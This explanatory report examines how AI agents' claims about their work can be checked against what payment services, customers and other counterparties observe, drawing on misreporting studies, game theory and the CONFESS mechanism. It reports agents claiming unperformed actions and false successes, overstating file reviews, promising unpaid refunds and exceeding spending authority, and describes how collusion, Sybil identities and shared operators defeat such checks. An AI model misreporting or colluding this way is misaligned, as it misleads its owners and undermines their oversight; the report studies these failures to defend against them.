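# Checking what AI agents claim against what their counterparties observe

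## What the other party to an interaction can and cannot check

AI agents are software systems in which a large language model plans a task, carries it out with tools such as databases, browsers and payment services, and reports the result. The person who set the task seldom follows every step, so they often rely on the report, which can be wrong or misleading. One remedy, called local verification, is to compare the report with what the other parties to the agent's interactions observed. This requires only someone who was present for the part being checked, not a central observer of the whole system.

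In one example, a shop's agent handles complaints and tells the shop that it checked an order for fraud and refunded $120. The payment service received the refund call, and the customer saw the money arrive. Nobody but the agent saw whether it did the fraud check. The owner is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, here the shop. The operator runs the agent and keeps its logs, and may be a different company that rents the agent out. Counterparties are the parties the agent deals with directly, here the payment service and the customer. Writers who draw such dealings as a network call them neighbours. Any false or misleading part of the agent's statement is a misreport, whether or not it is deliberate.

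Agents often misreport their work, at least in programming, where most of the measurements come from. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real development sessions with records of the preceding work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies user complaints about delegated work, 10.3% of which concern an agent that claimed an action it had not performed. Users only complain about false claims they notice, so this share is a poor measure of how often agents make them. It is unclear how well either figure applies to shops and refunds.

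### Shared, one-sided and staged outcomes

A refund is a shared outcome, which the agent and a counterparty both observe, so anyone can compare their accounts of it. If the agent reported a $120 refund but sent $20, the payment service's record and the customer's bank statement would both contradict the report. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then never paid. The customer could easily have refuted any claim that the money had been sent.

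A test environment can stand in for the counterparty. AppWorld is a benchmark of everyday tasks in email, calendar, shopping and payment apps. Its unit tests check whether the apps' state changed as the task required, and the agent files a status of success or fail at the end. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines 1,879 runs that failed those tests and in which the agent had filed a status. In 1,425 of them, the agent reported success. Because the sample contains only failed runs and excludes agent designs that always file success, these figures don't estimate how often agents misreport in general. They do show that checking the counterparty's records can catch many failures that agents report as successes.

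By contrast, only the agent's side could observe the fraud check, and the customer's $120 looks the same if the check is skipped. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest measured parallel in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, then read the transcripts to see which files the agents had opened. They counted a file as opened if one line unique to it appeared anywhere in the agent's tool results. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response was misleading because it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Without repeating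 the work, someone who received only the finished review could not have told whether the agent had opened every file.

This affects how to read statistics about detected misreports. Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 false or unsupported claims by type and classed 69.3% as overstated success, such as announcing a fix that does not work. But they drew these claims from cases where a user objected and the agent then conceded. In one, an agent said that its change would create some missing database tables, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. A collection built this way probably over-represents claims that a user could test and under-represents those like the fraud check.

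Manipulable outcomes are visible to a counterparty but prove little, because the agent, the counterparty or both together can stage them. Suppose the shop requires its agent to send each order to an outside screening service. The service can confirm that a query arrived but not that the agent read the answer, and an agent could send the query after paying the refund. Or suppose the "customer" is an accomplice who never bought anything. The payment service and the recipient will both truthfully confirm a refund of $120, but the shop has still lost the money.

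An agent can stage misleading evidence without meaning to. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recounts an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a second agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a fitting name. Every agent that came across the file was right that it existed but wrongly treated it as proof that the list did too. Four of them searched for the list for four days while humans told them there was nothing to find.

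### Logs, monitors and auditors

Local verification competes with three more familiar ways of checking an agent, and it is worth being clear about what each can see.

The agent's log is the obvious place to look for the fraud check. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes an agent's plan and report, which are text it wrote, from its log, which is the sequence of tool calls it executed. If the log holds no query about the order before the refund, the agent probably did not check it. No counterparty could establish that on its own. The log's weakness is that the operator keeps it, may have reasons to defend the agent, and will often refuse to show it to another company.

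An outside auditor is someone with no part in the interaction who examines it afterwards. Given good records, an audit can work well, and software can do much of it. Yang and colleagues built a detector that reads a report together with the full record of the preceding work. On 419 reports it reached a macro-F1 of 93.06% (a score that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight), about 13 percentage points higher than the same underlying model given a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims. That result depends on having the full record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes more generally that verifiers often rely on the same information as the worker they are checking. If the log is incomplete or the payment tool returned a wrong value, the auditor works from the same faulty information. The main reason to ask the customer is that their bank statement never passed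 through the agent. An auditor can ask the customer too, but the audit then rests on local verification.

A central monitor collects data from all participants in a system and can find patterns that no pair of them would notice. For example, it can detect many sellers' agents raising prices together, which a customer who sees one price cannot. However, this requires somebody with the standing to collect everyone's data, and often nobody has it.

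That last point is the main argument for local verification between organisations. Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, wrote a report for the Australian government, which published it in August 2026. The report distinguishes deployments by how much common governance binds the agents. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can read all the logs, and asking counterparties adds relatively little. Where several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, each one's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary unless the rules provide for combining them. On the open internet there may be no shared rules and no platform in between. The report says failures can then arise from interactions that "no single organisation's controls can reach". One of its examples is an agent that claims to have completed a job it did not finish. The counterparty is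 already outside the owner's boundary, where the owner's control systems do not reach.

The other party does not see everything. Reid and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent with authority to spend $20,000, whose owner cuts the limit to $10,000 halfway through a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, and it closes the deal above the new one. The seller observes every step of the bargaining but cannot know that the agent has exceeded its authority.

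The report is a framework drawn from existing research and conversations with industry, and it does not measure how often any of this happens. As of mid-2026, it found few organisations deliberately connecting agents to each other, so the counterparties today are mostly ordinary services and human customers. Payment systems are perhaps furthest along. The report notes that with Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank can each recognise that an agent made the purchase.

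Others can use what a counterparty saw only if there is some record of it. The counterparty may sign a receipt, which is a record of one interaction, as a payment service could for each call it receives. A client may also post a rating of the agent to a public ledger. What a receipt proves depends on who signs it. Reid and colleagues point out that when a participant signs a record of its own agent's actions, the signature proves only that the participant has committed itself to that account, not that the actions happened. A counterparty may also pass on relayed information, meaning information about more distant parties that the receiver did not observe. If the payment service tells the shop that the customer's bank credited the money, the shop has only the service's word for it.

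### When the prospect of a check deters

A check can have an effect before anyone carries it out, provided that whoever decides what the agent reports expects to pay for a misreport. Let g be the gain from misreporting and q the probability that the counterparty sees the relevant outcome. Let r be the probability that a counterparty who has seen it reports it truthfully, and L the penalty that follows such a report. Assume for now that the misreporter keeps g even when caught. Misreporting then brings in g for certain and costs q × r × L on average, while honest reporting brings in nothing and costs nothing. For a party that cares only about expected gains and losses, misreporting does not pay when

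q × r × L > g

In an invented example with g = 10, L = 20 and q = 0.8, if the counterparty reports truthfully 90% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.9 × 20 = 14.4, which exceeds the gain of 10 and deters misreporting. If the same agent faces the same penalty but the counterparty reports truthfully only half the time, the expected penalty is 8, and the agent gains on average by misreporting. The expected penalty equals the gain at r = 0.625.

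The result depends on the assumption that a party who is caught keeps the gain. If they must return it, the condition becomes q × r × (L + g) > g, and with r = 0.5 the left side is 12, which is enough. So recovering the money, where possible, can substitute for a more reliable witness.

In the refund example, q differs for each part of the agent's sentence. It is close to 1 for the amount, because the payment service records every call. It is zero for the fraud check, so no penalty, however large, deters a false claim about it. The value of r depends on more than the counterparty's honesty, because a customer with nothing to gain may not bother to report. Reid and colleagues note that language models tend to overweight praise relative to criticism when they aggregate reports about an agent's reputation, so a truthful complaint may count for less than it should.

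The condition omits several things that can reverse its result in practice. One is false accusation, as when the customer receives the $120 and denies it. If an honest agent has a probability f of being penalised anyway, it expects to lose f × L, and deterrence requires (q × r − f) × L > g. In the favourable case above, with r = 0.9, an f of 0.25 lowers the left side to 9.4, and misreporting becomes profitable again. A heavier penalty can restore deterrence if f is below q × r, but it also does more harm to the honest agents it hits. Once f reaches q × r, no penalty works, because honest agents are at least as likely to be penalised as dishonest ones.

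The condition also treats q as given, but q depends on whether counterparties look. Yang and colleagues found that once a user had challenged a claim, settling it took another 4.3 messages from the user on average and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time. A customer may reasonably decline that effort over a small sum. And if agents are known to report honestly, counterparties have little reason to look, so q falls and misreporting becomes worthwhile again.

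Collusion, where an agent and its counterparty agree on a false account, directly lowers r. If misreporting gains an agent 10, it can pay the counterparty anything less than 10 for certain silence and still do better than by reporting honestly. An agent can also confirm its own story through Sybil identities, which are many identities under one party's control that pose as independent ones. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could trace the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 human principals. When identities are easy to create, L also falls, since an agent with a ruined reputation can return under a new name.

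Finally, an agent may err without responding to incentives. Smyth and colleagues did not instruct their agents to deceive or put them under pressure to conceal anything, and their definition of overclaiming requires no judgement about intent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment with deliberately faulty tools. Agents pointed out the fault 91% of the time when a tool returned an open error message, but only 59% of the time when it returned a wrong value that looked plausible. An agent that repeats a wrong refund amount because its payment tool returned one has made no choice that a penalty could deter. Reid and colleagues note more broadly that dismissal and liability, which restrain human employees, do not apply to agents. For such an agent, q × r is still the chance that a false claim about a shared outcome comes to light, and that may be reason enough to ask the counterparty.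 L can have a deterrent effect only through the owner or operator, who can restrict, repair or replace the agent.

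## How many observers are needed: results from repeated games

The deterrence condition takes the penalty L as given. Between organisations, often nobody has the power to impose one, so it has to come from the other parties, who can stop dealing with a cheat or treat it worse in future. Game theorists study such penalties with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice each round and can respond to what happened in earlier rounds. The versions relevant to local verification are those in which each player sees only some of the others and depends on reports about the rest.

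In these models, each round of delay multiplies a payoff's value to a player by the discount factor δ, which lies between 0 and 1. This factor can represent impatience or the probability that the dealings continue after each round, in which case they last 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. By a folk theorem, if δ is close enough to 1, players can sustain almost any individually rational payoffs in equilibrium. Payoffs are individually rational if each player gets at least what they could secure if all the others turned against them. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will find such an equilibrium.

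The prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. Suppose two players each earn 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who cheats a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Cheating could be a seller's agent reporting a delivery that it never made. Both players cooperate until someone cheats and then defect forever. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, so it does not pay when

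3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. The cheat gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round, and that stream of losses plays the part of L. Patience supports worse arrangements too. The same two players could take turns exploiting each other, for about 2.5 each per round, and a folk theorem covers that outcome as well.

### Two observers and a public announcement

In a repeated two-player game, the victim sees the cheating and can punish it without help. But many customers deal with a shop's agent only once, so a cheated customer has no later round in which to retaliate, and later customers did not see the cheating.

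Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996), in *Communication in repeated games with private monitoring*, studied groups in which only some members observe each player, but anyone can publicly announce what they saw. They proved that if at least two others observe each player, the group can achieve payoffs arbitrarily close to any individually rational ones as the discount factor δ approaches 1.

To see why one observer causes trouble, suppose only the customer can tell whether a refund arrived, and the customer announces that it did not. Everyone else hears the same announcement whether the agent kept the money or the customer is lying. If the group always believes the customer, the customer can have an honest agent punished at will, but if it never does, the agent can cheat freely. Punishing both of them after every complaint removes the customer's motive to lie, but also the motive to make true complaints.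 And if whatever hurts one of them helps the other, every possible response rewards one of the two suspects.

If the payment service observes the refund too, the group can compare two announcements. If both observers announce that no money was sent, the group punishes the agent, and if both announce that it was, play continues as before. If the announcements conflict, the group knows that one observer is lying but not which. In *Local Communication in Repeated Games with Local Monitoring*, Laclau (2012) handles this case by lowering both observers' future payoffs by a small amount ε. An observer who expects the other to tell the truth then does best by telling the truth too, because lying would lose it ε and a lone accusation does not get the agent punished. The honest observer would also lose ε if the other lied, which seems unfair, but in equilibrium neither lies, so neither loses ε. Fines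 for disagreeing reports use the same idea.

The loss can be small because sending a message does not in itself reduce an observer's payoff and a lone lie has little effect. But a small loss deters lying only if observers are patient. An observer who could gain 2 once by lying, and would then lose 0.1 in every later round, prefers the truth only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.952.

An observer who is already being punished for something else may welcome a conflict, because losing ε is better than the punishment it would replace. Laclau's construction therefore restarts the punishment when a punished observer makes an accusation that the other observer doesn't confirm. The other observer may then stay silent about real cheating, since some players may profit from prolonging the punishment, so the construction also gives the unpunished observer a small bonus for reporting. This scheme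 requires that the group can raise or lower one player's payoff without changing everyone else's in the same way.

Ben-Porath and Kahneman state that two observers are sufficient. Nava (2015), in the survey *Repeated Games and Networks*, says that two are "required" for arbitrary payoffs, and Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, also calls the condition necessary. Both claims concern a guarantee for every game in the model, and particular games can manage with fewer observers. For example, cooperation survives in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where each player has only one observer. Nava also points out that a folk theorem is trivial when players can treat each counterparty separately and each relationship has its own payoffs, since the two parties can then police each other. The need for a second observer arises when the punishment has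 to come from people who did not see the offence. Even one observer is enough, Nava reports, if players don't discount the future at all.

Counterparties may also not bother to look. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2003), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, model players who can observe each other perfectly, but whose payoff falls when they do. If the players can make public announcements and are patient enough, they can still get close to an efficient outcome. This holds even when observing lowers their payoff a lot, though δ then has to be closer to 1.

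### What slow news costs

Public announcements reach everyone at once. Suppose instead that an agent deals with a new partner each round, and that news of its cheating takes three rounds to arrive. It earns 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round after that. Cheating does not pay when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5(1 + δ + δ²) + δ³/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ³ ≥ 0.5, or δ ≥ 0.794. In terms of expected length, the agent must have nearly five rounds ahead of it rather than two. For a delay of k rounds the threshold is the k-th root of 0.5, so at ten rounds it is 0.933.

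The threshold depends heavily on whether the cheat can keep cheating while the news spreads. If it cheats once and then behaves until the punishment starts after the third round, it earns 5, then 3 twice, then 1 forever, and the threshold falls to about 0.68. An agent that can take many customers' money in parallel is closer to the worse case of continued cheating, while one that handles a single large order at a time may be closer to the case of cheating once.

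### Reports that pass from neighbour to neighbour

Without a public channel, a report has to travel through the network, and the players along the way may have reasons to stop it. *Communication with tokens in repeated games on networks* (Wolitzky, 2015) gives the simplest case, in which three players stand in a line and the middle one deals with both ends, who never meet. The ends would like to deter the middle player by agreeing that both will retaliate if it cheats either of them. But each end can learn that the other was cheated only from the middle player, who will not pass on the news.

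This cannot happen in a 2-connected network, where the remaining players can all still reach each other if any one player is removed. Every report then has two independent routes to every player. Wolitzky shows that these are the only networks in which ordinary messages can always replace public information.

Requiring a 2-connected network is stricter than requiring two observers for each player. For example, suppose two groups of three players share one member, and everyone within a group observes everyone else in it. Each of the five players has at least two observers, so Ben-Porath and Kahneman's condition holds if announcements are public. But if players can talk only to their neighbours, the shared member controls all communication between the groups, and the network is not 2-connected. A broker or platform that connects two sets of agents can be in the same position.

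Laclau's manuscript on local communication, which she marked as very preliminary, shows that when four players see their neighbours' actions and each sends the same message to all of their neighbours, a folk theorem holds if and only if the network is 2-connected. The hardest case is a square in which East and West are neighbours of both North and South but not of each other. If North cheats, East and West both see it, but East doesn't hear what West tells South. East therefore cannot know whether their reports conflict, so the two of them cannot start serving the joint penalty at the same time. North or South could be asked to relay the reports, but might not do so honestly.

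Laclau solves this by attaching a fresh random number to every message as a key. Suppose West truthfully reports North's cheating and East denies it. East must send the same message to both neighbours, so North also receives the denial. In the next round North announces that East lied and quotes East's key, and West passes this on to South. South compares the quoted key with the one East sent directly. West could not have guessed the number, so a match shows that a player who heard East has called the message a lie. South then disregards East and believes West. North can be cleared in the same way if East accuses it falsely.

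Oddly, this protocol requires North, the cheat, to expose a lie told in its own favour. North has no reason to refuse, but only because the proof covers one departure from the protocol at a time. If North departs by staying silent in that round, East and West still follow the protocol and tell South the truth. The exchange takes five rounds. If East and West become neighbours, all four players hear both reports, and the joint penalty for conflicting announcements works again without keys.

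The preprint *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) extends the result to any number of players. Players observe and talk to only their neighbours, but they may send each neighbour a different message. A folk theorem again holds if and only if the network is 2-connected.

False accusations are a serious problem here because the equilibrium gives players a motive to make them. Punishing someone can lower a player's own payoff, so the strategy gives punishers a bonus afterwards, and a player could accuse an innocent neighbour to collect it. To guard against this, Benso's protocol divides time into blocks of 2n′ − 3 rounds, where n′ is the number of players in the network's longest loop. Anyone who knows of an offence reports it in every round of a block. A player who doesn't yet know of it accepts the report only if the same neighbour sends it n′ − 1 times within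 one block and no other neighbour meanwhile delivers a matching key that marks it as a lie. Players who are neighbours of both the accuser and the accused can tell when a charge is false, and they then send out the accuser's key.

Benso proves that under these rules nobody ever accepts a false accusation, and that at least one more player learns of a real offence in each block. Everyone knows after at most

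1 + (n′ − 3)(2n′ − 3)

rounds. That is 6 rounds if the longest loop has four players, 15 if it has five and 120 if it has ten. Until then the players carry on as before, including those who saw the offence, and the punishment starts in the round after. In the prisoner's dilemma above, with permanent punishment and a cheat that earns 5 throughout the wait, a loop of four requires δ ≥ 0.906 and a loop of ten requires δ ≥ 0.994. The second figure corresponds to about 175 expected rounds. A faster protocol may exist, so these numbers illustrate the cost of this one rather than a limit on what is possible. Still, the theorem's phrase "for a sufficiently high discount factor" can conceal a great deal of waiting.

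The network can be less connected if players can pass on evidence that a relay cannot forge. *Fault Reporting in Partially Known Networks and Folk Theorems* (Tomala, 2011) shows that if players can share authentication keys in advance, they can report faults reliably exactly when removing any single link leaves the network connected. The two groups with a shared member meet this condition, although they are not 2-connected. Wolitzky shows that with tokens, players can always achieve whatever public information would have allowed, even on a line. The tokens are identical, and players can hand them to their neighbours. Players can say anything, but they cannot hand over more tokens than they hold. In the line of three, the end players start with all the tokens, and the middle player must earn some from one end to convince the other that it behaved well. The result requires that tokens be divisible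 and that everyone know how many each player started with.

### When the observers cannot tell who is to blame

In the models of Ben-Porath and Kahneman and of Benso, an observer sees exactly what a neighbour did. In Laclau's *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, players see only their own payoffs, so they notice that some neighbour cheated but may not know which. Similarly, a shop that loses money on an order might know that either its purchasing agent or its shipping agent failed, but not which one.

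A third party can resolve this if it deals with only one of the suspects. Suppose another company uses the same shipping agent but not the purchasing agent. If the shipping agent cheated, that company noticed a loss too. If it noticed nothing, it can clear the shipping agent, which leaves the purchasing agent as the suspect. This reasoning relies on Laclau's assumption that any player's cheating affects all of its neighbours. It fails if an agent cheats one client and serves the others properly.

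Laclau proves that in this setting a folk theorem holds if and only if no two players have the same neighbours, not counting each other. If two players share all their neighbours, no one can clear either of them of suspicion. In some games, a common neighbour can then punish one suspect only by rewarding the other.

Extra links don't always help. If all players are neighbours of one another, they share the same neighbours and the condition fails. It also fails in a square, where opposite corners have the same two neighbours, although the square is 2-connected. A ring of five or more players satisfies it, as do some branching networks in which some players have only one neighbour. The result needs weaker assumptions about observation than Benso's but stronger ones about communication, since players must be able to message anyone in the group, not only their neighbours.

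The third party might lie, so Laclau has cheats confess. A cheat loses nothing by confessing if the others are about to tell the truth anyway, and the confession keeps the third party from misleading anyone. Confession also helps when a player has only one observer. If that observer reports an offence, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the report is true, so the strategy punishes both players. The observer gains nothing by keeping quiet, because the cheat would confess. Punishing both is possible because payoffs depend only on neighbours and no third player is a neighbour of both, so punishing one doesn't interfere with punishing the other. In Ben-Porath and Kahneman's model, by contrast, every player's action can affect everyone.

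Players can sustain cooperation without sending messages or assigning blame, but they then also punish the innocent. Nava and Piccione (2011), in *Efficiency in Repeated Two-Action Games with Local Monitoring*, study players who can only cooperate or defect, must treat all their neighbours alike, and know only who their own neighbours are, not the rest of the network. Under the basic strategy, players answer each defection with one defection. In a ring of five, if one player defects, its two neighbours defect in the next round. The remaining two players see this and defect together in the round after. Simultaneous defections cancel out, so the punishment stops there and cooperation resumes. By then all five players have defected once, although only the first did anything wrong.

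If players do not discount future payoffs, this strategy restores cooperation after any finite run of defections on any network. With discounting, they need a more elaborate strategy, because a player who expects retaliation to spread by another route may prefer not to pass it on. The published version, *Efficiency in repeated games with local interaction and uncertain local monitoring* (Nava and Piccione, 2014), shows that efficient play is possible when players think every network structure has some chance of being the true one. This result is narrower than a folk theorem, since it covers only the efficient outcome of two-action games and not every individually rational payoff, but it assumes little about what players know about each other.

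### Which assumptions AI deployments could fail

| Result | What players see | Who receives messages | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Porath and Kahneman, 1996 | Exact actions of the players they observe | Everyone | At least two observers per player |
| Laclau, local communication | Neighbours' exact actions | All neighbours, who get the same message | Four players, 2-connected network |
| Benso | Neighbours' exact actions | Any chosen neighbours | 2-connected network of any size |
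| Laclau, imperfect monitoring | Their own payoffs | Anyone, privately or publicly | No two players with the same neighbours |
| Nava and Piccione | Neighbours' exact actions | Nobody | Two actions, and every network thought possible |

All five results assume that a fixed set of sufficiently patient players interact indefinitely. For an AI agent, whoever decides how it behaves must be patient. An agent started for one task and then shut down has no later rounds in which it could lose anything, though its operator may have thousands. Even a patient operator may be tempted to cheat if the stakes vary. If cheating leads to a loss of 2 in every later round, deterring it requires δ ≥ 0.980 when a single opportunity offers a gain of 100, compared with δ ≥ 0.5 when the gain is 2.

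Identities also have to last. A cheat that can change its name after each offence, as an agent rated on a public ledger might, earns 5 in every round, so no discount factor deters it. Removing names altogether is worse. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that cooperation fails in large anonymous groups with an uncertain number of members who always defect, however patient the other members are.

Four of the five results require observers to see actions exactly. The shop's refund has two such observers, the payment service and the customer, if both are willing to report what they saw, but the fraud check has none.

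Mistakes matter even for outcomes that both observers can see. Suppose that two honest observers each misread 5% of rounds, independently of one another. Their announcements then conflict in 9.5% of rounds, and both lose ε although nobody lied. In one of every 400 rounds without an offence, both wrongly announce one, which ends cooperation if punishment is permanent. If the two observers are agents built on the same model, they may well misread the same things. If their errors matched perfectly, they would never disagree, and they would jointly accuse an innocent player about once in 20 rounds.

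Forgiving strategies can tolerate only a limited number of errors. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies groups in which noise affects each player independently. In these groups, cooperation is impossible if monitoring provides much less information per player than the discount rate, which measures how quickly players stop caring about the future. So if a fixed amount of monitoring is spread over more agents, the agents must be more patient for cooperation to remain possible.

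The protocols of Laclau and Benso also assume that everyone knows the whole network. Agents on the open internet are unlikely to know who deals with whom, or how long the longest loop is. Nava and Piccione's result is the only one in the table that doesn't require this knowledge.

The absence of collusion is probably the hardest assumption to secure. An equilibrium rules out gains from deviating alone, but not gains from two players deviating together. If the agent pays both observers to announce falsely that a refund was sent, their announcements agree and neither loses ε. Each would lose ε by returning to the truth while the other kept lying, so the penalty that kept them honest now discourages them from telling the truth. Benso's protocol likewise allows at most one deviation per round. He conjectures that handling k at once would require a much more densely connected network, and he leaves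 coalitions as an open problem.

Software agents may be able to collude without a bribe, since one operator can run both observers. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, account owners had an average of roughly 88 accounts each. Two accounts with the same owner count as one observer in these theorems, and no one could tell from their announcements that they share an owner.

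## Comparing the two parties' reports: the CONFESS mechanism

Ben-Porath and Kahneman's theorem requires two observers for each player, but many trades have only one. If a buyer pays a seller's agent for goods, only the two of them know whether the goods arrived, and both have an interest in what goes on the public record. Jurca and Faltings (2004), in *"CONFESS". Eliciting Honest Feedback without Independent Verification Authorities*, proposed a way to learn the truth from these two parties' reports alone. It was meant for online markets where people trade directly or through software agents.

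### Who reports first

CONFESS needs a marketplace that can collect fees and keep a record of each seller's conduct. The marketplace sees the payment but not the goods. Before the trade it takes a small fee from each side, and after the delivery deadline it asks the seller what happened.

If the seller admits that it did not deliver, the marketplace records a negative report and returns both fees without asking the buyer. If the seller claims to have delivered, the buyer can confirm it, complain, or complain and stop dealing with the seller for good. When the buyer confirms, the marketplace records a positive report and returns both fees. When the buyer complains, the marketplace records a negative report, so the seller's record always follows the buyer's version. But it keeps both parties' fees, because one of them has lied and the marketplace can't determine which. Laclau's scheme similarly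 fines both observers when they disagree.

The marketplace can safely believe a seller that admits it did not deliver. Jurca and Faltings (2004) point out in *Truthful Reputation Information in Electronic Markets without Independent Verification*, the technical report behind the paper, that a seller that delivered the goods but denied doing so would bear their cost and damage its own record.

### Each party's best reply

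Suppose the price is $100, the seller spends $60 to supply the goods, and the buyer values them at $120. A negative report costs the seller $70 in later business. The seller's fee is $5 and the buyer's is $1. Each cell of the table gives the seller's gain and then the buyer's, in dollars.

| What the seller does | Buyer confirms | Buyer complains |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers and says so | 40, 20 | −35, 19 |
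| Keeps the money and claims delivery | 100, −100 | 25, −101 |
| Keeps the money and admits it | 30, −100 (buyer not asked) | – |
| Delivers but denies it | −30, 20 (buyer not asked) | – |

A seller that expects an honest buyer earns $40 by delivering, $30 by cheating and admitting it, and $25 by cheating and lying, so it does best to deliver and, if it has cheated, to confess. The incentive to deliver depends on the $70 the seller loses from a negative report. CONFESS relies on an existing reputation system to make that loss larger than the gain from cheating. If a negative report cost the seller only $50, it would earn $50 by cheating and admitting it, which is more than it earns by delivering.

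Getting an honest report from the buyer is harder. After a delivery, the buyer gains $20 by confirming and $19 by complaining, so it tells the truth. But a cheated buyer also does better to confirm, because it loses $100 instead of $101. The $1 fee discourages true complaints as much as false ones. In a single trade, the seller can foresee that a cheated buyer will confirm, so it keeps the money and falsely claims delivery.

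Jurca and Faltings therefore assume that both parties expect to go on trading, and that the buyer can instead use a completely trustworthy dealer who charges more. If that dealer charges $110, the buyer earns $10 per trade there. If a seller who gets away with cheating will cheat again, a cheated buyer who complains and leaves gives up $1 now and earns $10 on the next trade. A buyer who confirms and stays saves the $1 but loses $100 next time. Leaving is better if the chance of another trade is above about 1%. The seller then expects $25 and no further business from this buyer if it cheats and lies, but $40 now and more later if it delivers. Neither party gains by departing from honesty, so honest trade is an equilibrium.

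Unfortunately, it is not the only equilibrium. If the seller cheats in a fraction p of trades, a buyer who tolerates it earns 20 − 120p on average, which is more than the 10 from the dealer as long as p is below 1/12. The seller can therefore cheat occasionally and claim delivery every time, while the buyer confirms every claim to keep the relationship going, so the record shows no cheating. Jurca and Faltings's general formula, which also counts the buyer's fee, gives a limit of about 8% false reports in this example. The formula covers only equilibria where no other equilibrium would make one party better off without making the other worse off.

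### A reputation for complaining

A guest who was known to complain every time would not be cheated. In *"CONFESS". An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism for the Online Hotel Booking Industry*, Jurca and Faltings describe the fine as an investment. A guest who complains about a hotel that denies cheating pays the fine, but the hotel learns to expect another complaint if it cheats that guest again.

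For this to work, the seller must think it possible that the buyer is of a type that always tells the truth, even against its own interest. An ordinary buyer can then imitate that type. Suppose the seller initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the buyer is this type, and cheats only when it thinks a complaint is at most 50% likely. By Bayes' rule, each complaint at least doubles the seller's estimate of that chance, because the truthful type always complains and the seller thought a complaint was at most 50% likely. After three complaints the estimate is at least 80%, and the seller stops cheating. The seller only needs to expect the buyer to keep acting like the truthful type, even if it doubts that the buyer is one.

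Jurca and Faltings give the example of a hotel that charges $140 a night. Its guests return each year with a probability of 70% and could stay elsewhere for $14 more. If the hotel thinks there is more than a 25% chance that a guest is the truthful type, it cheats that guest at most once, and the probability of a false report falls below 0.3%. Without the uncertainty about the guest's type, the limit would be about 8.6%. Both figures assume a fine of $1 for the guest and $20 for the hotel. The paper's text swaps these fines, but its formulas then don't give 0.3%.

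In *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, 2007), Jurca and Faltings developed the idea further for services that can fail despite the provider's best efforts. In their version, a provider that admits a failure refunds the client, and the marketplace records a neutral report instead of a negative one. The marketplace asks for the client's report only if the provider claims good service, and it still charges the client a small fine for complaining.

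Their example is a pizza that costs 1 delivered and 1.2 at a restaurant, and is worth 2 to the client if it arrives hot. Delivering it promptly costs the provider 0.8 and succeeds 99% of the time. In the honest equilibrium, a client who receives a late pizza without a refund never orders again. The client doesn't have to complain, because losing the customer is enough to punish the provider. With a daily discount factor of 0.996 for the provider, the threat works if the client orders at least once every six weeks.

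Jurca and Faltings prove that clients never complain in any Pareto-optimal equilibrium, meaning one where no other equilibrium would make one party better off without making the other worse off. All the false reports in these equilibria are therefore undeserved praise, and the client's alternative to the service limits how many there can be. For example, a client might gain 1 from a hot delivered pizza, lose 1 from a late one, and gain 0.8 from eating at a restaurant instead. If a share γ of the pizzas come late without a refund, the client's average gain from delivery is 1 − 2γ. The client stays only while this is at least 0.8, so γ can be at most 10%. A competing delivery service would lower this limit, but a harsher penalty for the provider would not, because the client never complains and so never triggers it.

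The penalty does matter once clients can build a reputation for honesty. If a negative report costs the provider 2.5 and it thinks 20% of clients always tell the truth, it delivers bad service at most three times to a client who always complains. At 40%, it does so at most once. The article says the share of false reports then drops to 0.005, but its formula gives about 0.0005 when the client's fine is 0.01. Below about 25%, reputation does not improve much on the 10% limit, so the method works best in markets where many clients are already honest. All these figures are worst cases for rational players, not measurements from a real market.

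### Lies that benefit both parties

After a seller cheats, both parties may prefer to hide it. In the table, the seller ends up with $100 if the buyer confirms delivery and $25 if the buyer complains, so it would pay the buyer up to $75 for a false confirmation, which also saves the buyer $1. In the technical report, two matching reports of delivery count as true only if the seller cannot bribe the buyer.

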